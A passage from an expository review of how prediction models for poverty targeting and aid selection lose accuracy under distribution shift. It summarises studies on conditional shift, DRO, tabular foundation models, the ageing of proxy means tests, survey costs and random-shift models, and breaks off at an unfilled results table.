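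Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data by creating a problem with a known cause. They trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia without education data, then applied it in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. The method attributed 6.29 percentage points of the loss to conditional shift, with a standard error of about 1 point, and 0.78 and 1.35 points to the two changes in the mix of people. When the researchers added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data alone, its accuracy in Maryland was 70%.

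They also trained two models on samples with too many young people. One sample contained nobody over 25, and the method attributed almost all of the drop in accuracy to people missing from that sample. Collecting data on all ages raised accuracy in the general population from 66% to 73%. The other sample included older people but too few of them, and reweighting alone raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

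The result depends on which traits the records contain. If the West Virginia model had used education from the start, the move to Maryland would have been much closer to a covariate shift. The method also requires overlap between the source and target populations. Because it needs outcomes from the target, a programme can use it to explain a failure but not to predict one.

### How common conditional shift is

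Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used this decomposition in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* to classify shifts in American census data and in records of taxi rides and road accidents. For each pair of populations, they took the best boosted-tree model, measured its loss of accuracy and calculated how much of the loss came from conditional shift. They report on 169 pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In 87% of these, conditional shift caused more than half of the loss.

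They also compared 22 methods, each with 200 combinations of settings, to see whether accuracy in the source predicts accuracy in the target. An R² of 1 would mean perfect prediction.

| Task | Source and target | Loss of accuracy (points) | Share due to conditional shift | R² between source and target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
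| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The researchers created the age shift by sampling, but the other three shifts are real. The strong link in TableShift therefore seems to hold mainly when the mix of people changes. Programme staff who expect only this kind of change can reasonably choose the model that performs best on their old records, but those records are a poor guide to how a model will perform in a different economy.

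The evidence that conditional shift is the usual problem comes mostly from moves between places. The change in New York over seven years was mainly a covariate shift. This is encouraging for a programme that stays in one region, but it comes from one task in one state. TableShift also concentrates on differences between groups and places. According to *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025), a newer benchmark called TabReD splits records by date instead. Gardner and colleagues found no clear relation between conditional shift and loss of accuracy in their tasks, so whether conditional shift is the usual problem may depend on the data and on how researchers measure a shift.

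Liu and colleagues looked for the people whose outcomes differed most between California and Puerto Rico. They trained a separate model in each place, weighted the records towards the mix of people common to both, and fitted a small decision tree to the differences between the models' predictions. The differences were largest for graduates in jobs such as management, business and education. These jobs usually require good communication, and Puerto Ricans mostly speak Spanish, so the researchers added a census question about English proficiency. With this question included, the California model's loss of accuracy in Puerto Rico fell from 10.3 to 2.1 percentage points. The question made no significant difference when they applied the model in South Dakota.

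The researchers also added 250 records from Puerto Rico, with known outcomes, to the training data. Accuracy improved more when these records came from people the decision tree had identified than when they were drawn at random. An aid agency entering a new district could do something similar with a small survey, though it would first need some outcomes from the district to know whom to visit.

DRO was much less reliable than these changes to the data. It was competitive in only three of the seven settings that Liu and colleagues examined closely, and its results varied widely with how it was configured. Tree-based models were competitive in six of the seven. They lost about as much accuracy as other models when the population changed, so their advantage probably comes from fitting the source data better.

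An August 2025 version by Wang, Liu, Cui and Namkoong covers 8 data sets, 172 pairs of populations, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Conditional shift is again the most common kind, and DRO does no better than ordinary methods. Model class and tuning matter more than the uncertainty set or its radius.

In a 2024 talk, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, Namkoong described an analysis of 10,000 DRO models. The choice between trees, linear models and neural networks had by far the largest effect on accuracy in the target, while the effect of the uncertainty set was inconsistent across outcomes. The worst-case distributions also did not resemble those in the real states, so the models had been trained for shifts that did not occur.

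### Language-model embeddings

If missing information causes many conditional shifts, a model with more background knowledge might perform better under them. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, tested this idea with a language model. They wrote each census record as text, in the form "The [feature name] is [value]". The language model turned this text into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents its meaning, and a small neural network learned to predict the outcome from those numbers.

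The test covered all 7,650 transfers from one American state to another across three outcomes, counting the District of Columbia or a similar territory as the 51st state. Zeng and colleagues counted how often each method won, excluding transfers where the winner led by one percentage point or less. They then fine-tuned the small network by training it further on 32 people from the target state whose outcomes were known.

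| Outcome | Embeddings alone | Embeddings and 32 target outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Best in 85% of moves | Best in 86% |
| Change of address | Best in 78% | Best in 86% |
| Public health insurance | Best in 45% | Best in 56% |

The competing methods included boosted trees and five forms of DRO. On public health insurance, fine-tuning raised the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, by an average of 1.2 points across all moves and by 5.4 points in the 500 moves with the strongest conditional shift.

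Even the version without fine-tuning used target data, because the researchers used another 32 known outcomes to choose the settings of every method. An aid agency could collect 64 outcomes by interviewing households in a new district, but a scholarship fund would have to wait years for 64 graduation results. When Zeng and colleagues used all 64 outcomes to choose settings, instead of splitting them evenly between choosing settings and fine-tuning, the results were clearly worse for change of address and health insurance, and slightly worse for income.

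### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN and TabICL, learn from millions of artificial data sets before being applied to real ones. Given labelled records and new ones, the model predicts the new outcomes in a single pass, without further training. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) point out in *When to Trust a PFN* that the labelled and new records in each artificial data set come from the same distribution, so the training includes no examples of a changed population.

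Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine tabular foundation models on three TableShift tasks, though two needed too much memory for one task. The researchers measured how often a model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it, which is closer to what a selection programme needs than plain accuracy. The score generally fell in the target, by 0.003 to 0.060 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest drops were in predicting high levels of lead in children's blood, where the source and target differed in household poverty. Models that scored better in the source also tended to score better in the target. The experiment did not include boosted trees, so it cannot show whether they or the foundation models cope better with a shift.

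Drift-Resilient TabPFN is a version of TabPFN trained on artificial data sets that change over time. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on 14 data sets, some of them made from images, and found that it did not close the gap. Its accuracy on the shifted data was on average 1.4 percentage points below that of the standard version.

They instead propose a test that warns the analyst when a new batch of records differs from the old ones. The analyst briefly retrains the last part of the model to stay correct on a set of old records with known outcomes while contradicting its own earlier predictions on the new batch. If the new batch resembles the old records, these two aims conflict and the error on the old records stays high. An unusually low error therefore suggests that the new batch is different. To decide what counts as unusual, the analyst repeats the procedure with many batches of old records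 in place of the new one.

A programme could run this check as soon as applications close, before it knows any outcomes. In the 14 data sets, the alarm matched or beat 15 alternatives at detecting harmful shifts and raised fewer false alarms when a shift was harmless. The proof that it works covers only very severe shifts, and none of the ten benchmarks that Nguyen and colleagues checked met the proof's conditions. Without outcomes, no alarm can detect a conditional shift that leaves the applicants' characteristics unchanged, such as a loss of remittances that no registry records.

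### Whether the comparison is fair to DRO

DRO is designed to limit worst-case risk, but benchmarks usually report average accuracy on one target at a time. A method can therefore succeed at limiting worst-case risk and still score lower than its competitors. With a single target, the ranking may also depend on which pool the researchers chose, as it does for the original model and its rival in the running example.

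The worst result over many targets is a fairer test. Namkoong used this measure with 50 target states and found DRO unreliable there too. It did work as intended for public health insurance, where boosted trees trained on a worst-case distribution were more accurate in the worst state but much less accurate across all the states. A ministry that has to serve every region might accept that trade-off, but an agency about to expand into one particular state probably would not. Ordinary trees are also strong on this criterion. In *Subgroup Robustness Grows on Trees* (2022), Gardner, Popović and Schmidt tested more than 340,000 configurations on eight data sets and found that tree-based models did well across subgroups, even compared with methods designed for robustness or fairness.

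Another objection is that the benchmarks often compare different classes of model. In both TableShift and the 2023 experiments by Liu and colleagues, the DRO methods used simple neural networks, while the strongest ordinary methods used trees. Gardner and colleagues tried some other combinations and the results did not change qualitatively, but they call for more tests.

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) avoids this problem by adding DRO to an existing foundation model. TabPFN predicts each person's outcome from a weighted average of the outcomes in its labelled records. In a simulation where two large groups made up 90% of those records, typically only 23% of the weight in predictions for members of small groups fell on records from their own group. At that 90% share, accuracy was about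 31% in the worst group, against an average of 66% across groups.

Kim and colleagues grouped the records automatically by clustering people with the same outcome, and used group DRO to adjust 0.016% of the model's parameters. The typical weight from a small group's own members rose to 56%. Across five real benchmarks, accuracy in the worst group was substantially higher on average than with the original model, and average accuracy across groups stayed competitive. This is good evidence that DRO can protect small groups when the class of model is the same. However, like group DRO in general, the method does not address the conditional shifts that dominate when a model is moved between states.

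Tuning is the hardest problem for DRO. Gardner and colleagues chose every method's settings by accuracy on held-out source data, as did Liu and colleagues in their main comparison. Like cross-validation of the radius, this favours settings that suit the source population. For the shift from California to Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues also chose settings by accuracy in Puerto Rico. DRO then did notably better, but so did the tree-based models.

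Target data are often missing when an analyst has to choose a model. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*, a commentary on business applications, cites new marketing campaigns, natural disasters and entry into new markets as examples. Liu and colleagues tried three ways to choose settings from source data alone: the highest average accuracy, the smallest difference between subgroups and the highest accuracy in the worst subgroup. In Puerto Rico the three gave similar results, and none matched the improvement from using target data. A programme with a few dozen outcomes from the new pool can use them to choose DRO's settings, but also to compare ordinary models or fine-tune one. DRO would be most useful to a programme without such outcomes, which has no reliable way to choose DRO's settings.

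## Tests on past records of poverty targeting

Some surveys measure the consumption of the same households every year or every few years. With these records, a researcher can fit a proxy means test to one round, identify the households it would have selected, and use a later round to see how many of them were poor by then. Unlike most benchmarks, this method counts the places that a programme would have given to the wrong people.

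### How fast a proxy means test goes out of date

Aiken and colleagues used 25 survey rounds conducted from 2008 to 2019 in Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Peru, Tanzania and Uganda. They kept only the households that took part in every round of their country's survey, which left between 424 households (Tanzania) and 3,393 (Ghana) per country. For each country, they fitted a linear regression to a random three quarters of the households and tested it on the rest, choosing the predictors from 28 to 68 traits. They repeated this with 100 random splits and averaged the results.

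To imitate a programme that updates nothing, they trained the formula on one round, scored the test households on their traits from that same round, and compared the ranking with consumption in a later round. In Ghana, for example, they could check a formula and registry from 2009 against consumption in 2013 or 2017. This gave 67 measurements, with gaps of one to ten years. They then fitted a straight line through zero:

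increase in targeting error = β · years since the last update + noise

For a programme that covers 30% of households, β is 1.7 percentage points a year, on top of the 37.1% error of a fresh test. After five years the error is about 46%. Choosing households at random would give an error of 70%, so a fresh test avoids about 33 points of error and a five-year-old one about 24. The yearly increase is similar for programmes of other sizes:

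| Share of households covered | Error with fresh data | Increase per year (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 1.7 |
| 20% | 47% | 1.9 |
| 30% | 37% | 1.7 |
| 40% | 29% | 1.5 |

The rate varies much more between countries, from 0.8 points a year in Tanzania to 3.9 in Uganda, so a ministry with its own panel survey should measure the rate in its country.

The detailed results come from a September 2023 draft labelled preliminary, and some of its figures conflict. For instance, the formula's R² falls by nine points a year in the introduction but by six in the results. The one-page abstract that Aiken and colleagues published that year covers only four African countries and reports the same increase in error of 1.7 points a year, starting from 42.4%.

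Earlier estimates vary widely. According to the draft, Brown and colleagues found that errors rose by 7 to 9 points within one or two years in five African countries, but they tested the fresh formula on the same households they used to fit it, which made it look too accurate. A study in Burkina Faso found an increase of 2 points a year. Two other studies, covering three years in Bolivia and nine months in Sri Lanka, found little or no increase.

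A more flexible algorithm does not slow the decline. Boosted trees started with an error 2.2 points lower than the linear formula's, but their error rose by 1.9 points a year instead of 1.7, so their lead would disappear after nine or ten years. Aiken and colleagues compared five algorithms, none of them a form of DRO, and found similar declines for each.

### Stale records and stale formulas

A programme can update its formula with a new consumption survey, update its registry by visiting every household again, or do both. To separate the two effects, Aiken and colleagues let the formula and the household data age independently, which gave 223 combinations of survey rounds. With d for the years since the last household visit and m for the years since the last fitting of the formula, their estimate for a programme covering 30% of households is

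increase in targeting error = 1.85 · d + 0.65 · m − 0.15 · d · m

in percentage points. Old household data therefore do about three times as much damage per year as an old formula. The last term matters when both are old:

| Age of household data | Age of formula | Increase in error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 years | 8.8 |
| 5 years | New | 9.3 |
| New | 5 years | 3.3 |

The results in the first two rows are too close to rank, but they suggest that a new formula helps little when the registry is five years old. The formula reflects how current traits relate to current consumption, but the registry records traits from five years ago.

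An old formula does more harm by other measures. Each year of age in the formula lowers R² by 4.8 points, almost as much as a year of age in the household data (5.4). This is probably because several years of economic growth would put the formula's estimates of everyone's consumption off by the same amount, which lowers R² but doesn't change the ranking.

As the first section noted, the ageing of household data looks more like a conditional shift than a covariate shift to a formula that uses recorded traits. In the test where nothing is updated, the mix of recorded traits is the same in training and in testing, so every density ratio is 1 and importance weighting would return the original formula. Let R be a household's recorded traits and X its current ones. If the old record adds no information once the current traits are known,

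P(Y|R) = Σ P(Y|X = x) · P(X = x|R)

where the sum runs over all possible current traits x. On the day of the visit, X equals R. As the record ages, households with the same R come to have more and more varied X, and P(Y|R) changes even if P(Y|X) does not.

Robust training cannot undo this. Suppose that 100 households have identical records and none was poor when interviewed, but 20 are poor five years later. Any model gives all 100 the same score, so the programme either pays all of them, including the 80 that are not poor, or pays none and misses the 20 that are. A larger uncertainty set may change whether the programme pays them, but it cannot identify the 20. At best, a programme could build its formula from traits that change slowly, such as adults' schooling, instead of household size, though this would lose some accuracy at the start. Aiken and colleagues note that some countries have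 tried such formulas, but without a systematic method.

Formulas are easier to correct than records, and old surveys may still help with that. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) criticises the usual practice of discarding the previous survey when refitting a formula, and proposes a Bayesian update that combines the old and new surveys. If two equally precise surveys put the weight for piped water at 0.45 and 0.30, the combined estimate would be about 0.375. Combining them makes the estimate more stable if the true weight is constant, but if piped water has become common among poor families, the old survey moves the estimate away from the true weight. The paper acknowledges that old and new data may not be equally relevant, and cites the results from Burkina Faso, where community members' rankings of who was poor predicted future poverty better than the formula did but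 also became less accurate with time.

### How often an update pays

Frequent updates cost money that could have gone to poor families. Aiken and colleagues collected survey costs from published sources and converted them to international dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries. The median cost of visiting a household for the registry was $13.31. A new consumption survey cost $3.33 per household when spread over all households in the registry. They then compared 100 schedules, with intervals of one to ten years for each kind of update. For each schedule, they added the yearly cost of the surveys to the benefits that went to the wrong households because the data were out of date.

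Their estimates give the following yearly costs per registered household for a programme whose benefits average $200 per registered household, if it updates everything at once:

| Years between updates | Surveys | Misdirected benefits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $16.6 | $0 | $16.6 |
| 3 | $5.5 | $4.5 | $10.0 |
| 5 | $3.3 | $8.2 | $11.5 |
| 8 | $2.1 | $12.2 | $14.3 |

Updating every three years is cheapest. More generous programmes lose more from each mistake, so they should update more often. Aiken and colleagues recommend updating every one or two years when benefits average more than $250 per registered household, every two to four years between $80 and $250, and every six to ten years below $80. Among the programmes of 13 countries in 2015, the best interval ranged from one year in Mexico, where benefits averaged $1,465, to ten years in Benin, where they averaged $20. The median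 was two years, and most were between one and three, but programmes are typically updated only every five to eight years.

In the example, updating every three years instead of every eight saves only about $4 per household, or 2% of benefits. With benefits as high as Mexico's, yearly updates would save about 5%. But this method counts only misdirected money. It treats a grant to a family just above the cut-off as entirely wasted, and assumes that a very poor family that misses out loses no more than the value of the grant. When Aiken and colleagues used a welfare measure that gives poorer households more weight, even more frequent updates were worthwhile.

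### Predictions during an economic shock

Registry records usually go out of date gradually and fairly regularly, but a recession or a conflict can make them misleading within months. Yoshida, Kawashima and Takamatsu (2026) studied this problem for estimates of national poverty rates in *Survey-to-Survey Poverty Monitoring under Economic Shocks*. Low-income countries run full consumption surveys only about once every seven years, so analysts fit a model to the last one and apply it to a shorter, newer survey that does not measure consumption.

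The World Bank's *Poverty monitoring in crisis* summarises tests with pairs of surveys from three countries. In each country, the researchers trained a linear regression, a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network on the first survey and applied them to the second. They first used the usual slow-moving traits, such as housing and schooling, then added questions whose answers change quickly, such as whether the household ate meat or sugar in the past week.

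| Country | Poverty before | Poverty after | Predicted from slow-moving traits | Linear regression with fast-changing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda, COVID-19 lockdowns | 18.5% | 21.9% | A fall | 21.2% |
| Afghanistan, severe crisis | 38.3% | 54.5% | 34% to 43% | 53.3% |

In Rwanda, where the economy was growing, all four algorithms did well without the extra questions, because housing and other traits improved along with consumption. The choice of algorithm made little difference in any of the three countries.

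Extra questions help by turning part of a conditional shift into a covariate shift. Suppose that, among families with a given house and schooling, those that ate meat last week have 0.4 more log consumption than those that did not. A crisis then cuts the share that ate meat from 70% to 30%. Average log consumption falls by 0.16, which means consumption falls by about 15%. A formula based only on housing and schooling predicts no change. If the formula also includes whether the family ate meat, the crisis changes the distribution of X, and the average prediction also falls by 0.16.

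This works only if eating meat still predicts the same level of consumption. Yoshida and colleagues show that estimating a poverty rate requires more, because the whole distribution of consumption among families with the same answers must not change. If half of these families gain and half lose by equal amounts, their average is unchanged but more of them may be poor. Corral Rodas, Ham and colleagues (2025) simulated the same kind of prediction in *Stress Testing Survey to Survey Imputation* and found that reweighting often failed to remove the bias when the economy had changed between surveys.

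A national poverty rate measures how many people need help, but a programme must also choose whom to help. Beuermann, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Shooting a Moving Target*, tested this selection on 4,049 families from Colombia's social registry, whom they asked about income, jobs and possessions in 2019, 2020 and 2021. They fitted a proxy means test to 2019 incomes and used it to select families for a hypothetical programme for the extremely poor.

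During the 2020 crisis, the main earner lost a job in 55% of households, compared with 31% the year before. The share of extremely poor households that the test missed rose from about 30% to 35%, then returned to its earlier level in 2021. The researchers tried three remedies for 2020:

- Updating the records of families that had lost possessions made almost no difference. Only 2.7% of households had sold any, perhaps because few people could afford to buy them.
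- Adding the main earner's job losses and gains to the formula kept the share missed at about 30%. The programme grew from 47% to 51% of registered households.
- Raising the cut-off by 30% without any new data roughly halved the share missed. The programme then covered 64% of households, and the share of other households that it wrongly included rose from 29% to 45%.

The last two remedies both enlarge the programme. When Beuermann and colleagues kept its size fixed, job data hardly changed the number of errors. Welfare still rose when the programme covered 10% or 30% of households, because job data helped it reach families with especially severe losses. For a programme with a fixed number of places, information about a shock may therefore be worth less than the results on national poverty rates suggest. Even the modest gain may be overstated, because the researchers estimated the effect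 of job changes on income from 2019 and 2020 data, which include the crisis. A government at the start of a crisis would not have that estimate.

The results from Colombia seem to conflict with the finding that old household data do the most damage, but the update there covered only possessions lost over a year or two. Over longer periods families also have children, split up and move house, and a full visit records all these changes.

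### Choosing a model before the outcome is known

The World Bank also ran a competition to test whether analysts can tell which of their own models will work after a shock. The competition, described in the World Bank's *Poverty Prediction Challenge* (2026), ran from November 2025 to February 2026 and attracted 1,322 registered participants and more than 500 valid entries. Participants received three surveys with consumption data and had to predict household consumption and poverty rates for three newer surveys from which the organisers had removed the consumption data.

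During the competition, participants could see their models' scores on data from 2015 to 2018. The final ranking used data from 2022, after the pandemic. Each participant could submit several models but had to choose one for the final ranking. The World Bank's *Best within years, wrong across years* reports that nearly half of the participants did not choose their best model. Of the participants whose best model would have put them in the top ten, only one finished there. Models that did well on the earlier data generally did well on the later data, but small differences between models often disappeared or reversed.

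Many models built on standard traits also predicted that poverty had fallen when it had risen. The World Bank gives the example of a country where as many people have jobs as before but real wages have collapsed. A model that uses employment as a sign of prosperity will miss the fall in living standards. Because many models erred in the same direction, averaging them would not remove the error.

The task may have been somewhat harder in the competition than in practice, because participants did not know which country the data came from and could not check their predictions against news of its economy. The results are also weaker evidence about ranking individual households. Overestimating every family's consumption by the same percentage distorts the estimated poverty rate but does not change which families are chosen for a fixed number of places, as in the earlier drought example. Such an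 error would do more harm if a programme paid everyone below a cut-off, or if a ministry divided its budget between regions by predicted poverty.

### Mobile phone data in Haiti

Phone records might avoid some of these problems because people generate new ones whenever they use their phones. A model can estimate a subscriber's wealth from patterns such as how often they call and how much credit they buy, without another visit to the household. Aiken and colleagues cite an earlier result in which this approach had a targeting error ten points higher than a fresh proxy means test. They infer that the phone-based approach could be the better choice once a proxy means test is six or more years old. This inference assumes that the phone model stays accurate.

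Barriga-Cabanillas, Korb and Lybbert (2024), in *Time Is (Not) Money*, tested this in Haiti. A national survey had recorded people's possessions in 2018. In April 2021, they reached some of the same people by phone. They matched 505 of these people to the records of Haiti's largest mobile operator and calculated a wealth index from 14 possessions, such as a fridge or a car. They then trained boosted trees to predict this index from four months of phone use in 2018–19 and applied the model to the same months two years later.

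The correlation between predicted and actual wealth fell from 0.44 to 0.37, and R² fell from 0.19 to 0.13. Depending on the measure, the model lost roughly 15% to 30% of its predictive power. A model trained on the later data did even worse, with a correlation of 0.32 and an R² of 0.10, although the abstract presents the drop as a loss compared with that model.

| Training data | Test data | Correlation | R² |
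|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Early | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Early | Late | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Late | Late | 0.32 | 0.10 |

The comparison between the last two rows somewhat favours the early model. The researchers had trained it on the same 505 people they tested it on, whose wealth in 2018 was related to their wealth in 2021, whereas they tested the late model on people it had not been trained on. Still, nothing in these results suggests that retraining would have restored the lost accuracy. Phone use may have become less informative about wealth. Barriga-Cabanillas and colleagues point to the pandemic, which changed people's movements and calls, and to apps such as WhatsApp, which hide whom people contact and how often. People's wealth also changed, and fewer than half of those in the poorest fifth in 2018 were still there in 2021.

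The early model also performed poorly in rural areas, where an aid programme would probably need it most. In a larger sample of 1,129 people from the 2018 survey, the correlation between predicted and actual wealth rank was 0.37 in urban areas and only 0.04 among the 124 rural people. Richer and better-educated people were more likely to remain in the study, so results from the 505 who did are a poor guide to how well the model would work for the poorest.

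### Answers that decide who gets paid

People have little reason to hide a motorbike from a research survey, because no grant depends on their answers. Applicants to a programme that pays by formula do have a reason. Past surveys therefore cannot show how much accuracy a formula would lose once applicants learn which answers count. Questions about conditions that change quickly help most in a crisis, but they may be the easiest to answer falsely, because an interviewer can see a tin roof but not whether the family ate meat last week.

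Beuermann and colleagues tried to allow for misreporting by assuming that 8.7% of people would falsely report a job loss or conceal a new job, and their results hardly changed. They took the figure from a study in Uruguay, where eligibility for a cash transfer reduced formal employment among single mothers by 8.7 percentage points. But leaving a formal job is not the same as lying about one, and the rate in Colombia could be quite different. They also cite an experiment in Indonesia in which adding possessions to a proxy means test did not distort what people reported about them, but this is little evidence of how accurately people would report jobs or meals.

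Panel surveys also miss changes in who applies. Statistical agencies choose the households, usually at random, whereas a programme may attract mostly people who live near its office or have heard of it from neighbours. Aiken and colleagues excluded households that missed a round. They also point out that a real registry would lack newly formed households, which would reduce accuracy further, but they did not measure this loss. Accuracy in a working programme could therefore fall faster than 1.7 points a year.

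### More data or more transfers

Money for surveys could instead pay for more transfers. In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) used 2015 data on 4,694 Ethiopian households to compare the two uses. They assumed that surveying a household costs $13 and that each transfer is worth $100 a year, both in international dollars. They assigned the average predicted consumption to households without survey data, since the programme would have no individual information about them.

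With $1,300, a programme can pay 13 more households or survey 100 more. If 60% of the households next in line are poor, the extra transfers reach about eight poor families. The surveys are the better use of the money only if they redirect more than eight existing transfers from families that are not poor to families that are. In general, let V be the value of the programme, a the share of households it pays and s the share it surveys. At the best division of a budget,

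(∂V/∂a) / (∂V/∂s) = 100/13 ≈ 7.7

so paying one more percent of households should do 7.7 times as much good as surveying one more percent. If the ratio is higher, the programme should move money from surveys to transfers, and if it is lower, it should do the opposite.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues first measured V by the number of poor households that received a transfer. They assumed that a typical programme surveys 20% of households and pays 5%, and found that such a programme already divided its money about right between surveys and transfers. It should expand both as its budget grows.

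They then used a standard welfare function in which extra money is worth more to poorer households. With their settings, $100 does about seven times as much good for a household that consumes $500 a year as for one that consumes $1,000. Under this function, the same programme should spend more on surveys and pay fewer households, and a new programme should spend much of its initial budget on data. Counting poor households gives a transfer the same value whether the recipient is just below the poverty line or far below it, so a formula that can tell these households apart scores little better on that measure.

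A third comparison kept the surveys at 20% of households and varied the size of the transfer. Under the same welfare function, the typical programme would do more good by making larger payments to fewer households. With a bigger budget, smaller payments to many more households became the better choice.

In this simulation, the traits and consumption come from the same survey, so every record is up to date. In a real registry, a five-year-old interview still gives some information about a household, so a second visit there may be worth less than a first visit to a family the programme knows nothing about. Each kind of visit costs about $13, so a programme with an old and incomplete registry would have to estimate their value separately before deciding where to send its interviewers.

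## A model of many small random changes, tested on asylum seekers and pupils

*Learning under random distributional shifts* (Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler, 2023) represents social change as the sum of many small random shocks. A worst-case set instead treats next year's applicant pool as if an adversary had chosen it to make the model fail. Real pools change because of thousands of events, such as a factory closing or a bus route opening, most of which have no connection with the model. In the paper's framework, the mix of characteristics X can change in any way, as long as the same kinds of people occur in every period. The relation of Y to X can also change, but only through random shocks that average to zero.

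### Three ways to predict a late outcome

Suppose a scholarship fund wants to predict whether new applicants would graduate. For an old cohort it knows who passed the first year (Y₁) and who graduated (Y₂). A recent cohort has finished only its first year. For the new applicants, the fund knows X alone. It has three options:

- The standard predictor learns graduation from the old cohort: E_old[Y₂|X].
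- The proxy predictor learns first-year results from the recent cohort and uses them in place of graduation: E_recent[Y₁|X].
- The hybrid predictor learns from the old cohort how graduation depends on first-year results and X. It uses this to estimate each recent student's chance of graduating, then learns to predict those estimates from X alone: E_recent[E_old[Y₂|Y₁, X]|X].

In an example where all applicants have the same grades, half of the old cohort passed the first year. Of those who passed, 80% graduated, as did 20% of those who failed, so 50% graduated overall. In the recent cohort, 70% passed the first year. The standard predictor gives new applicants a 50% chance of graduating, the proxy gives them 70%, and the hybrid gives 0.7 · 0.8 + 0.3 · 0.2 = 62%. The hybrid would match the standard predictor if first-year results had no bearing on graduation, and it would match the proxy if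 everyone who passed the first year, and no one else, graduated.

### Strength of the shift times sensitivity

The theory assumes that each outcome's probability P changes randomly from one cohort to the next, and that the change averages zero whatever the previous change was. It also assumes that the change has variance κ · P · (1 − P), where κ, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the shift. With κ = 0.02, a probability of 50% typically moves by 7 percentage points and one of 5% by 3 points. A shock may affect many kinds of people at once, as an economic boom does.

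Let κ₁ be the strength of the shift from the old cohort to the recent one, κ₂ the strength of the next shift, and D = Y₂ − Y₁. With unlimited data, and ignoring a remainder of order κ₁κ₂, the expected squared errors are

standard: κ₁ · E[(Y₂ − E[Y₂|X])²] + K

hybrid: κ₁ · E[(Y₂ − E[Y₂|Y₁, X])²] + K

proxy: E[(E[D|X])²] + κ₁ · E[(D − E[D|X])²] + K

The expectations on the right are averages over the old cohort. The error is the distance from the true average outcome of people with the same X, not from each person's own outcome. The last term, K = κ₂ · E[(Y₂ − E[Y₂|X])²], comes from the shift between the recent cohort and the new applicants. No method can reduce it, because nobody has outcomes from after that shift.

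Each κ₁ term is the strength of a shift multiplied by the predictor's sensitivity to it. Under the two assumptions, a shift moves the average of any quantity by an amount whose variance is κ times the variance of that quantity among people with the same X. The standard predictor accounts for none of the movement in Y₂, while the hybrid accounts for the part that appeared in first-year results. The proxy's first term is the error from using the wrong outcome. It does not depend on the shift, and it remains if first-year results overstate graduation for some kinds of applicants and understate it for others.

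With κ₁ = κ₂ = 0.02, the scholarship example gives these errors:

| Predictor | Error from the first shift | K | Total | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.02 · 0.25 = 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 10.0 points |
| Proxy | 0.02 · 0.20 = 0.0040 | 0.0050 | 0.0090 | 9.5 points |
| Hybrid | 0.02 · 0.16 = 0.0032 | 0.0050 | 0.0082 | 9.1 points |

The proxy does fairly well here because passing and graduating were equally common in the old cohort. If first-year results were 10 points too high for half the kinds of applicants and 10 points too low for the others, the proxy's squared error would rise by about 0.01 and its typical error would rise to about 14 points.

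Even without the assumption about variance, the hybrid does at least as well as the other two if the relation of Y₂ to Y₁ and X stays the same in all three cohorts. The published version, *Learning Under Random Distributional Shifts* (2024), gives the example of a disruption that makes new jobs scarce, so that people keep the jobs they have. Employment after one year then changes a lot, but employment after two years changes much less among people with the same first-year record. With limited data and no shift, the standard predictor is more precise than the hybrid if the old cohort is larger than the recent one, as it usually is, since a programme can pool many years of records.

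### Pupils in Tennessee

Project STAR, a study of class sizes in Tennessee from 1985 to 1989, has complete records for 3,033 pupils. Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler predicted second-grade test scores from traits such as date of birth, race, eligibility for free lunch and class size. They tried four proxies, whose correlation with the outcome ranged from 0.18 for kindergarten attendance to 0.81 for the first-grade test.

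They split the pupils at random into three cohorts. To create a shift, they shuffled some pupils' traits once in the recent cohort and twice in the old one. Across 1,000 random splits, the hybrid did about as well as the other two predictors or better, with every proxy and at every level of shuffling. With first-grade maths as the proxy (correlation 0.72), the hybrid explained more than twice as much of the variation as the standard predictor once the shuffling affected over half the pupils. Under the heaviest shuffling, none of the methods learned anything useful.

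The design favoured the hybrid because shuffling traits kept each pupil's two scores together, which preserved the link between proxy and outcome, and because the old cohort was always further from the target than the recent one. Shuffling also only weakens the relation of Y to X, whereas the shocks in the theory are as likely to strengthen it. The test is therefore weak evidence that real changes resemble the shocks in the theory.

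### Asylum seekers in the Netherlands

The Dutch test used real changes. Its data cover about 46,000 people with asylum permits whom the authorities assigned to homes between January 2014 and August 2018. Y₂ was the share of time a person worked in the first two years, and Y₁ was the share in the first year. Y₁ alone explained 62.5% of the variation in Y₂. The relation between Y₂ and people's characteristics was not very stable over time. For people assigned in the year from June 2016, models trained on others from that year explained 12.6% of the variation in Y₂, while models trained on the same number of people from the year before explained 8.1%.

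The researchers then simulated placing the people who arrived from June to August 2018. At that point they would have had two-year outcomes only for people assigned before June 2016, and one-year outcomes for those assigned before June 2017. They fitted separate boosted trees for each of the 35 labour market regions. They also repeated the test after deliberately damaging the data. They shuffled first-year employment for half of the people to weaken the proxy, and shuffled the characteristics of half of those assigned before June 2016 to add shift.

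| Squared error, in thousandths | Standard | Proxy | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
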